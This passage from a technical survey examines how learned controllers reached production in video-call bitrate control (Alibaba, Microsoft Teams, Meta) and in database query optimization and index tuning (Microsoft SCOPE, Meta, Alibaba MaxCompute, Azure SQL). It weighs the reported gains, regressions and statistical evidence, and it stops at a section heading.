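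With plain switching, the learner misses whatever happens while the rule controls the bitrate. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the reward for each switch, and the penalty grew steeply with delay. Over time, the network should learn to avoid the situations that trigger a switch. As a cruder fallback, the sender's phone returned to the standard WebRTC controller if it lost contact with the server or if quality stayed low.

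In a one-hour testbed run, switching to GCC as a fallback reduced stalling from 2.30% to 0.99% of the time. The system switched to GCC 17 times, for a total of only 28 seconds, or less than 1% of the session.

The live trial lasted a month and covered 543 hours of video from 151 users of a test version of the iPhone app.

| Sessions | Stall rate, WebRTC | Stall rate, OnRL | Throughput in Mbps, WebRTC | Throughput in Mbps, OnRL |
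|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.04% | 1.75% | 1.48 | 1.46 |
| On 4G | 2.14% | 0.67% | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| On Wi-Fi | 2.05% | 2.13% | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| Changing networks | 8.23% | 2.27% | 1.42 | 1.53 |
| Steady networks | 0.14% | 1.13% | 1.49 | 1.39 |

With OnRL, the overall stall rate fell by 14%, but on steady networks it was eight times as high as with WebRTC. Zhang and colleagues suspect that OnRL kept testing higher bitrates when there was no spare bandwidth. Steady networks accounted for 63% of the recordings, so most sessions may have become slightly worse while a minority became much better.

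The exact sizes of OnRL's reported effects are doubtful. Every session used WebRTC for the first ten minutes and OnRL afterwards, so anything else that changes as a session goes on would look like an effect of OnRL. Random assignment would have avoided this. The figures for steady and changing networks are also hard to reconcile with the total. Weighted by the stated shares, WebRTC's stall rates would average 3.1%, but the reported total is 2.04%. The documented use of OnRL is a trial on live traffic.

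### Loki: fusing the rule with the network

*Loki* (2021), OnRL's successor at Taobao Live, addressed worst-case performance. It reports that occasional catastrophic events held learned controllers back, and attributes these events to the controllers' built-in exploration. The OnRL paper contains a small example. In ten minutes on a testbed, a learner without a fallback overshot the available bandwidth eight times, and each overshoot caused a spike in delay.

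Switching can limit this damage but not prevent it, because the detector acts only after delay starts to rise. It can also slow the learning. *Loss-tolerant neural video codec aware congestion control for real time video communication* (2024) gives OnRL as its example of a safeguard that protects viewers during training but makes the learner less efficient.

Loki lets the rule influence every decision instead. GCC outputs only a bitrate, so almost the only way to combine it directly with a neural network is to average their outputs. The team therefore first built a neural network that reproduces GCC's behaviour. Loki combines features from the internal layers of this copy and the reinforcement learning model, using learned weights for each set, before it chooses a bitrate. The combined network then continued to learn online in Alibaba's commercial system.

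The evaluation covered 101 million video sessions. At the 95th percentile, Loki's stall rate was 26% to 44% lower than the rule-based and learned alternatives', and its throughput was about 2% higher. DaTaobao Tech's *Machine‑Learning Based Bandwidth Prediction and Adaptive Streaming for Taobao Live*, a republished summary of the team's own account, reports a 14% to 27% reduction in stalls overall. Fusion was meant to produce this larger gain in the tail. These results are also more trustworthy than OnRL's because the sample was much larger.

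But fusing makes a controller's behavior harder to predict than switching does. With switching, engineers know that a readable rule will take over under a stated condition, whereas Loki contains only an imitation of the rule inside a larger network. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the application performance of Loki via algorithm optimization*, found that Loki's decisions often bounced between the lowest and highest available bitrates, and proposed a fix called Loki+. *Toward Optimal Live Video Streaming QoE* (2024) describes a separate successor, Loki-plus, which keeps the neural copy of the rule but pairs it with a model designed to retain what it learned from earlier conditions. Its evaluation also used a live video system.

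Loki was at least tested on live traffic. DaTaobao Tech describes both OnRL and Loki as deployed in Taobao Live, but doesn't report what share of sessions used them, so it's unclear whether either was on by default.

### Microsoft Teams: learning from old calls

Few companies would experiment on business meetings as they might on shoppers' video streams. The abstract of *Mowgli*, a research paper on rate control, calls the loss of quality during training "a nonstarter for many production services". *Reinforcement learning for bandwidth estimation and congestion control in real-time communications*, by Fang, Ellis and colleagues, describes an early attempt by Microsoft's researchers to use reinforcement learning on calls. The researchers later turned to offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on logs of past decisions and their outcomes without trying anything new on users. Microsoft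 released data based on real Teams calls for a public contest, the *ACM MMSys 2024 Bandwidth Estimation in Real Time Communications Challenge*.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*, Khairy, Mittag and colleagues (2025) report what happened when Microsoft put a learned controller into Teams. They needed a reward that reflected what people see and hear, so they had people rate degraded recordings from 1 to 5 and trained models to predict the ratings. Those models needed the actual sound and picture, which raised privacy and computing problems, so the team trained smaller models to estimate the same scores from measurements the app already collects, such as packet loss, resolution and freezes. The reward is a weighted average of the audio and video scores.

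The training data came from about a million calls in which Teams used its hand-written estimator, which is built on a Kalman filter, a statistical method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. One set of networks learns to predict the quality that follows each bandwidth estimate. The controller then learns to imitate the logged estimates, with each one weighted in proportion to exp(β·A). A is the advantage, or how much better than expected the predicted result is, and β sets how strongly the advantage affects the weight. With β = 1, an estimate with an advantage of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with an advantage of 0, and an estimate with an advantage of −1 gets about 0.37 times that weight.

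The new controller therefore learns mostly from choices the old one made, and gives more weight to those that worked. This can help because a rule may make a good choice at the wrong moment, as *Mowgli* found in GCC's logs. But the method has little data on choices the old controller never tried.

On a testbed with 30 network conditions, the trained Teams controller improved most over the baseline where packets were lost. At worst, its average score was 0.008 points below the baseline's, on a fixed connection of 3 megabits per second. OnRL had more trouble on steady networks like this one, probably because it explores during calls and the Teams controller doesn't.

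Microsoft first ran the controller in shadow mode for a small group, then increased its share of users in steps. In the final A/B test, Microsoft randomly assigned calls for two weeks, and the new controller handled more than 25 million of them. Among calls that users rated, the share rated poor fell from 1.80% to 1.60%, a relative drop of 11.41%. The average video score rose by only 0.05%, and the audio score barely changed.

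The team had chosen in advance to judge the test by the rate of poor calls, which makes the reported drop more credible. But the estimate is less precise than 25 million calls might suggest. The reported p-value of 0.0224 implies a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 21% for the relative reduction. If the two groups were equal in size and the ratings independent, that interval corresponds to only about 40,000 rated calls in each group, so most people evidently don't rate their calls.

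Oddly, the scores the controller was trained to raise hardly changed while people's ratings improved. A few calls may have improved a lot, which would barely move the average. If one call in 500 improved by a full point and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.002, about as much as the video score rose. This is a guess, because the published results give only averages for these scores.

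Khairy and colleagues write that the controller is deployed in production and serves millions of people a day. It is therefore probably on by default, but they don't say which calls it covers or describe any automatic switch back to the Kalman filter during a call. Other work on Microsoft's data is less advanced. *Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested its controller on replayed network recordings, so it belongs to the simulation stage. In *Offline Meta-learning for Real-time Bandwidth Estimation*, Gottipati, Khairy and colleagues (2024) built into Teams a model that selects among existing estimators based on network conditions, though this alone doesn't show that customers' calls depended on it.

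### Meta keeps the rule in charge

Meta's calling apps use a GCC-based controller that the company's engineers had tuned for years. According to Meta (2024), changes that improved quality on fast connections often made calls less reliable on slow ones, and vice versa. The code also filled up with special cases.

Meta kept its existing controller and trained models to identify the type of network and adjust the controller's settings to match. Engineers find good settings for each type in simulation, and the app downloads them when a call starts. One model uses the last ten seconds of data to classify packet loss as random or due to congestion, which addresses the weakness in GCC's loss rule. If the loss is random, the controller holds its bitrate instead of cutting it, raises it faster on high-capacity links, and sends extra packets from which the receiver can reconstruct lost ones.

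Another model uses the last four seconds of a call to predict congestion in the next four. Engineers can check each prediction four seconds later, so they can easily compare accuracy on real calls with accuracy in training. They can't check predictions about the type of packet loss this way, because nobody can observe the true cause.

In Meta's tests on users' devices, the congestion model reduced video freezes by 0.75 ± 0.18 and dropped connections by 0.33 ± 0.22. The model for random loss reduced freezes by 0.38 ± 0.12 and increased talk time by 0.154 ± 0.149. Meta gives no sample sizes or units, though the figures are presumably percentages. The gains are small compared with those at Alibaba and Microsoft, and the range for talk time only just excludes zero. Meta's post refers to a "deployment", but its evidence comes from experiments, so it documents only a trial on live traffic.

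Restricting a model to selecting settings limits how much it can improve or harm a call. But if the model misclassifies congestion as random loss, the controller will keep sending data into a full queue.

### Better rules and simpler models

Some of the reported gains may reflect GCC's weaknesses more than the benefits of learning. *Tight Loops, Smooth Streams* (Karimi, Fouladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that links an existing congestion control algorithm more closely to the video encoder, without a learned model. On recordings of cellular networks, it delivered 1.5 times GCC's bitrate and cut the 95th-percentile frame delay by 57%, or 2.2 seconds. On emulated and real networks, *Mowgli* achieved bitrates 15% to 39% higher than GCC's, with 60% to 100% fewer freezes. A hand-written design can therefore also beat GCC by a wide margin, though the two tests used different networks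 and so don't show which approach is better.

Song and Meo argue in *Debunking Reinforcement Learning for Bandwidth Estimation in Real-Time Communications* that bandwidth estimation doesn't need reinforcement learning and that a simple regressor, a supervised model that predicts a number, is enough. None of the three companies has published a live test of its controller against a model that simple.

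## How did learned query optimization reach production?

Researchers first tried to replace the query optimizer with a neural network. The systems that operators have since tested or adopted keep the old optimizer and adjust its settings. Microsoft turned one on by default for some workloads in November 2021. Meta and Alibaba have published good results from rerunning real queries, which is still the simulation stage. Many database jobs recur, unlike video calls, so operators have time to test a change before applying it.

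### One join, two plans

Suppose an online shop has a table of 1 million customers and a table of 10 million orders, and an analyst wants every order from customers in Paris. The database must join the tables by matching each order to its customer, which it can do in several ways.

In a nested loop join, the database finds the matching customers and looks up each one's orders through an index. If a lookup takes 1 millisecond, 2,000 customers take 2 seconds. In a hash join, the database puts the matching customers into a table in memory, then reads all 10 million orders once and checks each against that table. If this takes 8 seconds however many customers match, the nested loop is faster for fewer than 8,000 customers and slower for more.

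The optimizer has to choose before it knows how many customers match, so it estimates from stored statistics. Suppose they show that 10% of customers live in France and 2% live in a city called Paris. Optimizers commonly assume that such conditions are independent and multiply the fractions, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2%, or 2,000 customers. But nearly everyone in Paris lives in France, so the real number is close to 20,000. The optimizer picks the nested loop because it expects it to take 2 seconds, but it takes 20, while the hash join would have taken 8.

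Estimation errors compound as a query joins more tables, because the estimated result of one join becomes the input to the next. Friedman (2026), a Microsoft engineer who works on SCOPE, adds in the lecture slides *Cascades and the Scope system* that optimizers ignore uncertainty. They calculate a plan's cost at the expected number of rows, which isn't the same as its expected cost. For example, a hash table that just fits in memory at the expected size may spill to disk half the time, but the estimate doesn't account for those spills.

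In *Query Optimization in the Wild*, Tian (2025), also at Microsoft, cites tests by Leis and colleagues in which every database tested routinely misestimated row counts by large margins. These errors were so much larger than those from a simple formula for a plan's cost that the simple formula was good enough. Tian writes that the goal in industry has shifted from finding the best plan to avoiding very bad ones. For example, SQL Server can switch from a hash join to a nested loop while a query is running, based on the actual row counts. SCOPE's optimizer rules out plans that pair every row of one table with every row of another. A learned optimizer therefore competes with existing optimizers that already have hand-written protections.

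### From Neo to Bao

Neo, a research system from 2019, replaced the whole optimizer with a learned one that produced the query plans itself. It first imitated an existing optimizer, such as PostgreSQL's, and then improved by learning from the running times of its own plans. *AutoSteer* (Anneser, Tatbul and colleagues, 2023) reports that Neo and a later system called Balsa beat both open-source and commercial optimizers, but only under assumptions such as fixed data and a fixed table layout. Few production databases go unchanged for long enough to suit such a system, and training took too long to repeat often.

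In *Bao*, Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020), several of whom had also worked on Neo, blame the lack of practical gains on the amount of training required, failure to adapt to changes, and poor performance on the slowest queries. Bao keeps the existing optimizer and steers it with hints, which are settings that switch off some of its techniques for a single query. In the Paris example, a hint that rules out nested loops would have produced the hash join.

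For PostgreSQL, experts picked 48 sets of hints. When a query arrives, PostgreSQL's own optimizer makes a plan under each set, though many of the plans are identical. A neural network predicts how long each plan would take. Bao then chooses one using Thompson sampling, a method that tries each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best, given the results so far. This means Bao doesn't always choose the plan with the best prediction. PostgreSQL runs the chosen plan, and Bao records how long it took and periodically retrains the network on these measurements.

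Because the old optimizer makes every plan, Bao's mistakes can make a query slow but shouldn't make its answer wrong. Bao's network also has much less to learn than Neo's. But Bao can use only the plans that its hint sets produce. Marcus and colleagues report that Bao learned good strategies about ten times faster than earlier systems and also improved tail latency.

Those results came from experiments, so they belong to the simulation stage. Anneser and colleagues report that researchers have since applied Bao to systems including Vertica, Amazon Redshift and Microsoft's Azure Synapse, but this doesn't show that customers' queries depended on Bao.

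### Steering SCOPE

SCOPE's optimizer has 256 rules, each of which can rewrite a plan or choose how to carry out part of it. Turning each rule on or off gives 2²⁵⁶ possible settings, or about 10⁷⁷. Microsoft's researchers found that no small set of rules captured all the benefits, so they couldn't pick a few dozen settings by hand as Bao's designers had. Users already knew that the default settings were sometimes poor, and on a given day up to 9% of jobs carried hints that overrode them.

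In *Steering Query Optimizers*, Negi, Interlandi and colleagues (2021) made the search manageable by finding each job's span, the set of rules that can change its plan. They switched off the optional rules that the current plan used, switched on the ones that are normally off, and recompiled. They then switched off any further rules that the new plan used and recompiled again, until no new rules appeared. A span contains about ten rules on average, and ten rules allow 1,024 combinations, though some jobs have much larger spans.

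The team then drew 1,000 random combinations for each job and had the optimizer estimate the cost of each resulting plan. They reran the job with each of the ten most promising combinations in a pre-production environment, a step Microsoft calls flighting, and saved the best one for the job's next run. On workloads with 150,000 jobs a day, the new settings cut running time by 7–30% on average, and by up to 90% for some jobs. The 150,000 figure is the size of the workloads, not the number of jobs steered in live use, and the study belongs to the simulation stage.

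Zhang and colleagues spent the following year trying to move this method into production. Nobody could explain why a random combination of rules worked, so debugging was "almost impossible" when a job slowed down and someone filed an incident report. Recompiling every recurring job a thousand times and rerunning it ten times used a lot of machine time. Above all, the team could not reliably spot a bad combination before it reached a customer.

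### QO-Advisor's daily pipeline

QO-Advisor changes at most one optimizer rule per job. It runs entirely outside the optimizer, in a daily pipeline that processes the records of jobs that finished at least three days earlier.

The pipeline starts with recurring jobs, which repeatedly run the same operations on new data. It finds each job's span and collects features such as estimated row counts, bytes read and memory used. On one day, about 66% of jobs in the workload had at least one rule in their span, and the rest had no rules to change.

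A contextual bandit then proposes a change. For a job with ten rules in its span, it has 11 options: flip one of the ten, or do nothing. The reward is the optimizer's old cost estimate divided by the new one, capped at 2. Lowering the estimate from 100 to 80 gives a reward of 1.25, and lowering it to 10 gives 2 instead of 10. The cap keeps a few wild estimates from dominating the training. The bandit trains on randomly chosen changes, which provide the most information, while the pipeline acts on the changes the bandit currently ranks highest. Using both doubles the number of test compilations, but compiling a job takes little compute compared with running it.

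Detailed plan descriptions, like those Neo and Bao used, helped little as inputs. The list of rules in the span worked much better, particularly when the input also included which rules occurred together.

Next, SCOPE's optimizer recompiles the job with the proposed change. The pipeline drops the change if compilation fails or the estimated cost doesn't fall. Zhang and colleagues compared the bandit with random choice on about 3,550 jobs from one day:

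| Result of recompiling | Random rule | Bandit's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lower estimated cost | 10.6% | 34.5% |
| Same estimated cost | 35.4% | 32.1% |
| Higher estimated cost | 36.0% | 19.5% |
| Failed to compile | 18.0% | 13.9% |

The bandit found a promising change three times as often. But a third of its proposals still raised the estimate or failed to compile, and the recompilation step catches those.

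QO-Advisor tests the surviving changes in trial runs, the most resource-intensive part of the pipeline. It picks one job at random from each group of recurring jobs and runs it with and without the change. It starts with the jobs with the lowest estimated cost, allows up to 24 hours for each, and stops when the day's budget runs out.

A validation model then uses the trial to predict how much machine time the change will save in future runs. Machine time is the total processor and input/output time across all the machines that work on the job. The model is a linear regression, and a change passes only if the predicted saving is at least 10%. Operators can adjust this threshold to take more or less risk.

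Finally, the pipeline writes the accepted changes to a file, and SCOPE applies them as hints whenever a job from the same group arrives. The optimizer only looks up a stored hint, so no model runs while a customer's job compiles.

### Why exploration moved offline

Bao learns by trying plans on real queries, but Zhang and colleagues write that live experiments on systems like SCOPE are expensive, difficult or forbidden. SCOPE runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day, some critical to Microsoft's products, and they estimate that slowing even 1% of jobs could generate more incident reports than the product team could handle.

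In one experiment, the team turned off every filter based on estimated cost and flipped one random rule per job. Trial runs usually finish within half a day, but these hadn't finished after three days. Without the filters, plans orders of magnitude slower than the originals could get into the queue.

The cost estimates were good enough to rule out very bad plans but not to predict which plans would run faster. In trial runs of 950 jobs over five days, the change in estimated cost had no real correlation with the change in running time. More than 40% of the jobs with large estimated improvements ran slower.

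Trial runs have their own problem, the noise that the A/A test of SCOPE jobs showed, and choosing the apparent winners makes it worse. Suppose a rule change has no effect on 1,000 jobs, and each job's running time varies by about 10% from run to run. Hundreds of them will look faster in a single trial. A pipeline that keeps the change for those jobs will have selected them by chance, and the apparent savings will vanish on the next run. The team saw something like this in early tests, when more than 40% of the jobs regressed when run again a week later.

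Running every trial many times would have averaged out the noise but taken too much computing. The team instead optimized machine time rather than running time, because machine time is steadier. It varied by more than 5% in fewer than half the jobs. They also gave the validation model the change in the amount of data read and written, which stays nearly constant between identical runs. A plan that reads less data in one trial will probably do less work every time.

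They split two weeks of random trial runs by date, trained the model on the earlier runs and tested it on the later ones. The published accuracy figures come from 150 jobs on one day of the test data. Of the jobs the model predicted would save at least 10%, 85% achieved that saving and 91% saved at least something. The other 9% saved nothing, so some regressions will pass even when the model works as intended.

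### What Microsoft gained

The main results come from the pre-production reruns, described in the first section, of 70 jobs that matched QO-Advisor's hints on one day. Compared with the default plans, total machine time fell by 14.3% and total running time by 8.9%. The number of containers (the units of computing that SCOPE assigns to a job) fell by 52.8%.

Machine time fell for more than 80% of the jobs, by almost half in the best case, and rose by 15% in the worst. In the earlier work, which used random rule changes and no validation, it had doubled in the worst case. Running time was less well protected, because the validation model doesn't check it. About 20% of the jobs ran slower, one by about 45%.

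The savings also apply to few jobs, since Zhang and colleagues expect hints to match about 5% of the distinct jobs in a workload. If those jobs are of typical size, saving 14.3% on them saves about 0.7% of the workload's machine time. That could still be worth a lot of money at SCOPE's scale, but it is far below the 7–30% in the 2021 study, which measured running time and allowed any combination of rules.

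If a job slows down after release, engineers can see which single rule changed and reverse it. In the 2022 version, people had to do this themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe detecting regressions from later production runs as future work.

It isn't clear whether Microsoft still uses QO-Advisor. Tian was still citing it in late 2025 as an example of machine learning in a production optimizer. Friedman, who helped build it, has a lecture slide listing several things that SCOPE now learns from its history, including row counts, container sizes and memory, but not rule hints. The slide may not list everything, so the omission is only weak evidence that Microsoft withdrew QO-Advisor.

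### AutoSteer and Meta's dashboards

Bao needs experts to choose its hint sets for each new database. AutoSteer, from researchers at Intel, Meta and several universities, finds them automatically. It switches off one optimizer rule at a time, keeps the changes that make a query faster, and tries combining them. In one example, a query takes 60 seconds by default, 45 with rule 1 off, 40 with rule 6 off, and 30 with both off. Switching off rule 10 as well raises the time to 50. This search method works because, in the team's tests, the best hint sets were usually small and made up of changes that also helped separately.

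The team tried AutoSteer on PrestoDB, the open-source query engine that Meta uses. On a public benchmark, the most useful change was switching off HashGenOptimizer, a rule that computes the values needed for hash joins early in the plan. Computing them early helps with large tables, but with small ones it takes more time than it saves. Disabling the rule gave the fastest known plan for 75 of 137 queries.

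Anneser and colleagues then tested more than 3,000 queries that run daily for a dashboard at Meta, on a cluster with hundreds of machines and petabytes of data. To save computing time, they considered only that one change, and a neural network decided which queries should get it. The 99th percentile of query time fell from 19.1 to 12.9 minutes, a drop of about 32%, although they give it as about 20% in the paper's text. The median fell from 0.77 to 0.48 minutes. Always choosing the faster of the two plans would have brought the 99th percentile down to 9.8 minutes.

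A few queries took around 10 minutes longer. Anneser and colleagues call these regressions negligible because the slowest queries determine how long people wait for the dashboard, and those became faster overall. That is a fair way to judge a dashboard, but it wouldn't satisfy a customer who depends on one of the queries that slowed down.

Meta evaluated AutoSteer on this workload and did not report a rollout, so the system belongs to the simulation stage. Meta's engineers used what they learned from it to write a rule by hand that switches HashGenOptimizer on or off according to the predicted size of the input. The rule uses no neural network, and it fixed most of the slow cases they had seen in the dashboard workload.

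According to the paper, such tests are also hard to interpret because PrestoDB's optimizer doesn't track which data is already in a machine's cache, and the cache can affect a query's speed more than many plan changes do. A new plan may look faster only because an earlier query had loaded its data. The team therefore recommends looking at many runs of each plan, spread over a long period. It also warns against averaging relative changes. A query that goes from 50 to 200 milliseconds takes four times as long, but the difference doesn't matter for analytics, whereas cutting a 60-second query to 50 seconds is a useful improvement.

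### Alibaba's LOAM

Alibaba's MaxCompute data warehouse handles over 40 million queries a day across more than 100,000 separate user-created databases, called projects. *Learned Query Optimizer in Alibaba MaxCompute* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes LOAM, a steering system for MaxCompute, and explains why the usual research designs don't fit it.

One reason is that MaxCompute doesn't keep detailed statistics up to date by default, because its tables are so large and change so often. The native optimizer therefore makes rough guesses from past table sizes and turns off many of the rules that would reorder joins. The same query's processor use can also vary by up to 50%, depending on how busy its machines are. Like Microsoft, Alibaba found it impractical to run large numbers of alternative plans for training and too risky to let a half-trained model learn on customers' queries.

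LOAM therefore trains a neural network on the log, using past plans, their processor costs, and how busy the machines were at the time. For each new query, MaxCompute's optimizer produces several candidate plans under different settings, and the network predicts the processor cost of each. The network receives no data statistics, but it can learn something about table sizes because the same tables appear in many past queries. The load on the machines is unknown before a query runs, so LOAM uses an average load for every candidate.

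This design has a built-in distribution shift, because the log contains only plans that the native optimizer chose by default, but LOAM has to evaluate plans that the optimizer didn't choose. To address this, the team trains a second network to tell default plans from alternatives, and trains the first to represent plans so that the second can't tell them apart. If this succeeds, what the first network has learned about default plans is more likely to hold for the alternatives. The training requires generating some alternative plans but not running them.

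With this training, LOAM cut processor use by about 11% on one project, while a version without it raised processor use by about 8%. On another project, the reductions were 31% with the training and 7% without it.

The team tested LOAM in an environment that replays users' queries without disturbing the live service. They sampled 30 projects that had suitable training data and studied the five with the most room for improvement:

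| Project | Test queries | Saving in processor cost | Faster queries | Slower queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | 10% | 50 | 26 |
| 2 | 101 | 23% | 70 | 8 |
| 3 | 177 | about 1% | about even | about even |
| 4 | 573 | none | about even | about even |
| 5 | 126 | 30% | 10 | 5 |

In project 5, a large saving came from only about ten queries. In projects 3 and 4, as many queries slowed down as sped up, or slightly more, even though these were among the five most promising of the 30 projects. Weng and colleagues attributed this to too little training data and too little room for improvement.

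They conclude that at least 4% of MaxCompute's projects would save 10% or more. They multiplied the 40.5% of projects that have suitable data by the share of sampled projects that reached that saving, which was three in 30. That sample is small, so the 95% interval for the share runs from about 2% to 27%, which would put the total between 1% and 11% of projects.

LOAM limits regressions mostly before it goes live. It excludes projects with poor training data, ranks the others by expected benefit, and tests each project's model on replayed queries before anyone decides to use it. MaxCompute's experts also restricted it to six of the 75 available settings, partly to avoid drastically bad plans. In the tests, the native optimizer's plan was always among the candidates, so LOAM could choose it for any query. But the model under test makes that choice, so this doesn't protect against the model's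 own errors. Weng and colleagues describe no automatic return to the native optimizer after a project goes live. All their results come from replay, so LOAM's documented stage is simulation.

### Learned row counts

If bad plans come mainly from bad row-count estimates, engineers could correct the estimates and leave the rest of the optimizer alone. SQL Server has a feature that does this for repeated queries. It compares the estimated and actual row counts after a query runs, and can change whether later estimates assume that the query's conditions are independent, partly correlated or fully correlated. In the Paris example, full correlation means that everyone who meets the stricter condition also meets the other, so the estimate rises from 0.2% of customers to 2%. The optimizer would then expect 20,000 customers and choose the hash join. The first run is still slow, because the feature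 needs the actual row counts from that run to correct the estimate.

Tian describes this feature alongside one in Google's BigQuery that uses past runs to improve later plans, for example by swapping the roles of the two tables in a hash join. Both are in commercial products, but Tian gives no figures for their savings or regressions. *ByteCard* (2024) describes ByteDance's work on learned row-count estimates for its own data warehouse. At Microsoft, Zhang and colleagues left open whether better row-count estimates would add to QO-Advisor's savings or overlap with them.

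Tian reports that the industry remains hesitant about learned optimizers in general. Production systems are more complicated than research prototypes, engineers need to be able to explain and debug a plan, and a model trained on old queries may do badly on new ones. Training and running the models also costs money. *Towards Building Autonomous Data Services on Azure* (2024) likewise calls regression "a genuine concern" as workloads change. In November 2026, *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* still named regressions on some queries as an obstacle to adoption. As a general protection, commercial databases store earlier plans and go back to them when a new one is slower. The next section describes how SQL Server automated this.

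### What does steering give up?

A steered optimizer can run only the plans that the old optimizer can produce, so it may miss much of the possible gain. In LOAM's first project, the best candidate plan for each query would have been only about 15% better than the default on average. LOAM saved 10%, so a more accurate model could have gained a little more, but any further gain would have required different candidates. QO-Advisor is even more limited, since it flips one rule at a time and helps about one job in twenty.

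Nobody knows how much fully replacing the query optimizer with a learned one would gain in production, because the results for Neo and Balsa come from benchmarks. Steering the existing optimizer is usually defended as safer. Tian compares steering to fitting a pacemaker and replacement to a heart transplant.

Microsoft's experience shows that steering alone does not limit slowdowns. A single random rule change could make plans orders of magnitude slower, and Meta saw ten-minute regressions with only one rule involved. Microsoft reduced its worst case from a 100% increase in machine time to 15%, mainly by testing before release. Steering made that testing practical because 11 options per job are few enough to explore, and it left engineers with a change they could understand and reverse.

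A learned optimizer that replaces the database's own might, with enough work, become as safe as one that steers it. *RELOAD* (2026) extended Balsa, a replacement, with methods for retaining and transferring knowledge. On PostgreSQL, the combination had up to 2.4 times fewer regressions than Bao, which steers the existing optimizer. However, this result only counts regressions on benchmarks, and a single very slow query can harm an operator more than dozens of slightly slow ones.

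The operators' caution seems justified for recurring jobs. One trial can benefit many later runs, and a small saving on a job that runs every day adds up. Trials are much harder to justify for queries that run once, because a trial uses about as many resources as the query itself. These queries make up as much as 40% of SCOPE's jobs, and QO-Advisor leaves them to the old optimizer.

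## What happened when databases tuned their own indexes and settings?

Microsoft's Azure SQL Database can add an index to a customer's live database, measure the effect and remove the index if queries slow down. It has had to remove about 11% of the indexes it created. Only one step of that process uses a learned model. There is less evidence about learned tuning of a database's settings. The best-known field study tested it on copies of a bank's database, and the company behind the tuning software closed in 2024.

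### What an extra index costs

A secondary index is a sorted copy of one or more columns, with a pointer from each entry to the full row. Suppose the online shop from the previous section wants every order for one product, and 500 of its 10 million orders match. An index on the product column lets the database go straight to those 500 entries instead of reading all 10 million rows.

Each index also makes writing slower, because the database has to add every new order to the index as well as to the table. Suppose the product index saves 2 seconds of processor time on a report that runs 50 times a day, but adds 0.2 milliseconds to each of a million new orders a day. It would save 100 seconds a day on the report but add 200 seconds a day to writing the orders.

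Building every possible index to see which ones help would take far too long, so tuning tools rely on the query optimizer. Its "what-if" interface estimates how much work a query would take if a certain index existed. These estimates contain the same row-count errors as the optimizer's other estimates, so using an index can look faster than reading the whole table when it is really slower. The estimated work for writes can also be wrong, for example if the tool is given a sample of the workload with too few inserts. *AI Meets AI* (Ding, Das and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a significant fraction of cases, an index that should have reduced the work for a query increased it.

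### Automatic indexing in Azure

In 2019, Das, Grbic and colleagues described a service that recommended indexes for every database in Azure SQL Database and automatically created them for a large fraction of those databases (*Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database*). The service had been generally available for more than two years, and they reported that it significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases.

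The service monitors customers' queries and estimates how much each missing index would save. According to Microsoft's *Database Advisor performance recommendations for Azure SQL Database*, it repeats these estimates over time before recommending anything, so one unusual hour shouldn't be enough to trigger a new index.

Next, the learned filter, a classifier trained on the results of earlier indexes, discards recommendations likely to make little difference. Because the filter can only remove recommendations, its mistakes may leave a customer without a useful index but can't add a harmful one.

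Building an index on a large table takes a lot of processor time and disk capacity, so Azure SQL Database waits for a quiet period. SQLPerformance's *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) reports that the service delays the work while the load is above 80%.

Once the index exists, the service compares each affected query's resource use before and after. Microsoft's *automatic tuning overview* says this takes 30 minutes to 72 hours, and longest for queries that seldom run. A t-test, a standard statistical test, shows why more runs are needed. Suppose a query averaged 100 milliseconds of processor time before the index and 120 after, with a standard deviation of 30 in both periods. The test divides the difference by its standard error, √(30²/n + 30²/n), where n is the number of runs in each period. The result is about 1.1 with 5 runs per period, which chance could easily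 produce, and 3.3 with 50, which chance would rarely produce.

If the service detects a regression at any point, it reverses the change immediately. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in Brent Ozar's *What does Azure SQL DB Automatic Index Tuning actually do, and when?*, the service also reverses changes that bring no significant improvement. But if an administrator applies the same recommendation with a SQL command, the service does not run the comparison or reverse the change automatically.

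Wu, Dutt and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*, cite Das and colleagues for the 11% figure and attribute those reversals to slower queries. Customers' queries ran slower until the service removed the index. QO-Advisor, by contrast, tests its changes before any customer's job depends on them.

A case from July 2025 shows how an index can slow down writes. The service added an index to a reporting database and removed it about ten hours later. Its report showed that resource use had risen by 3.89% overall, but by 108.15% for the affected queries. Virtual-DBA, a database consultancy, first assumed that the index had slowed the reports it was meant to speed up. Neither the Azure portal nor the underlying log identified the query, so the consultants searched the recorded queries on that table from those ten hours. The heaviest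 was a bulk insert that had run 712 times, and each run had to update the new index. This evidence is circumstantial, because the consultants give no before-and-after figures for the insert itself, but the explanation is plausible. (They call the product Azure SQL Managed Instance. Microsoft's *Describe automatic tuning* lists automatic indexing only for Azure SQL Database, so they may have misnamed it.)

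Index recommendations are on by default. Automatic index creation is also available in production, but it is off by default, according to SQLShack.

### Meta tests indexes on a copy

Meta's index manager, AIM, first tests new indexes on a copy of the database. *AIM* (Yadav, Valluri and Zaït, 2026) describes a system with hand-written rules and no learned model, so it is a useful comparison for the Azure service.

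AIM starts by looking for queries that read much more data than they return. It estimates the most an index could save as (1 − r) × c, where r is the share of the data read that the query returns and c is the query's average processor use. If a query uses 0.1 processor cores and returns 1% of the data it reads, an index could save up to 0.099 cores. That is above the example threshold of 0.05 cores, so AIM would look for an index.

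AIM works out candidate indexes from the structure of each query instead of trying every combination of columns. If one query needs columns 1, 2 and 3 in any order and another needs only columns 2 and 3, a single index that starts with columns 2 and 3 can serve both. AIM then builds the best candidates on the copy and checks whether the optimizer uses them well. When it ranks them, it subtracts the overhead of keeping each index up to date, which Virtual-DBA's consultants blamed for the slow inserts.

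Yadav and colleagues promise "no regression" for production workloads, but their formal condition lets the cost of any query rise by up to a fraction that the operator chooses, such as 10%. Meta has validated AIM on thousands of databases that support production systems. Testing on a copy spares users from bad indexes, but it takes extra machines and can't show how an index will perform if the workload changes later.

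### Returning to the last good plan

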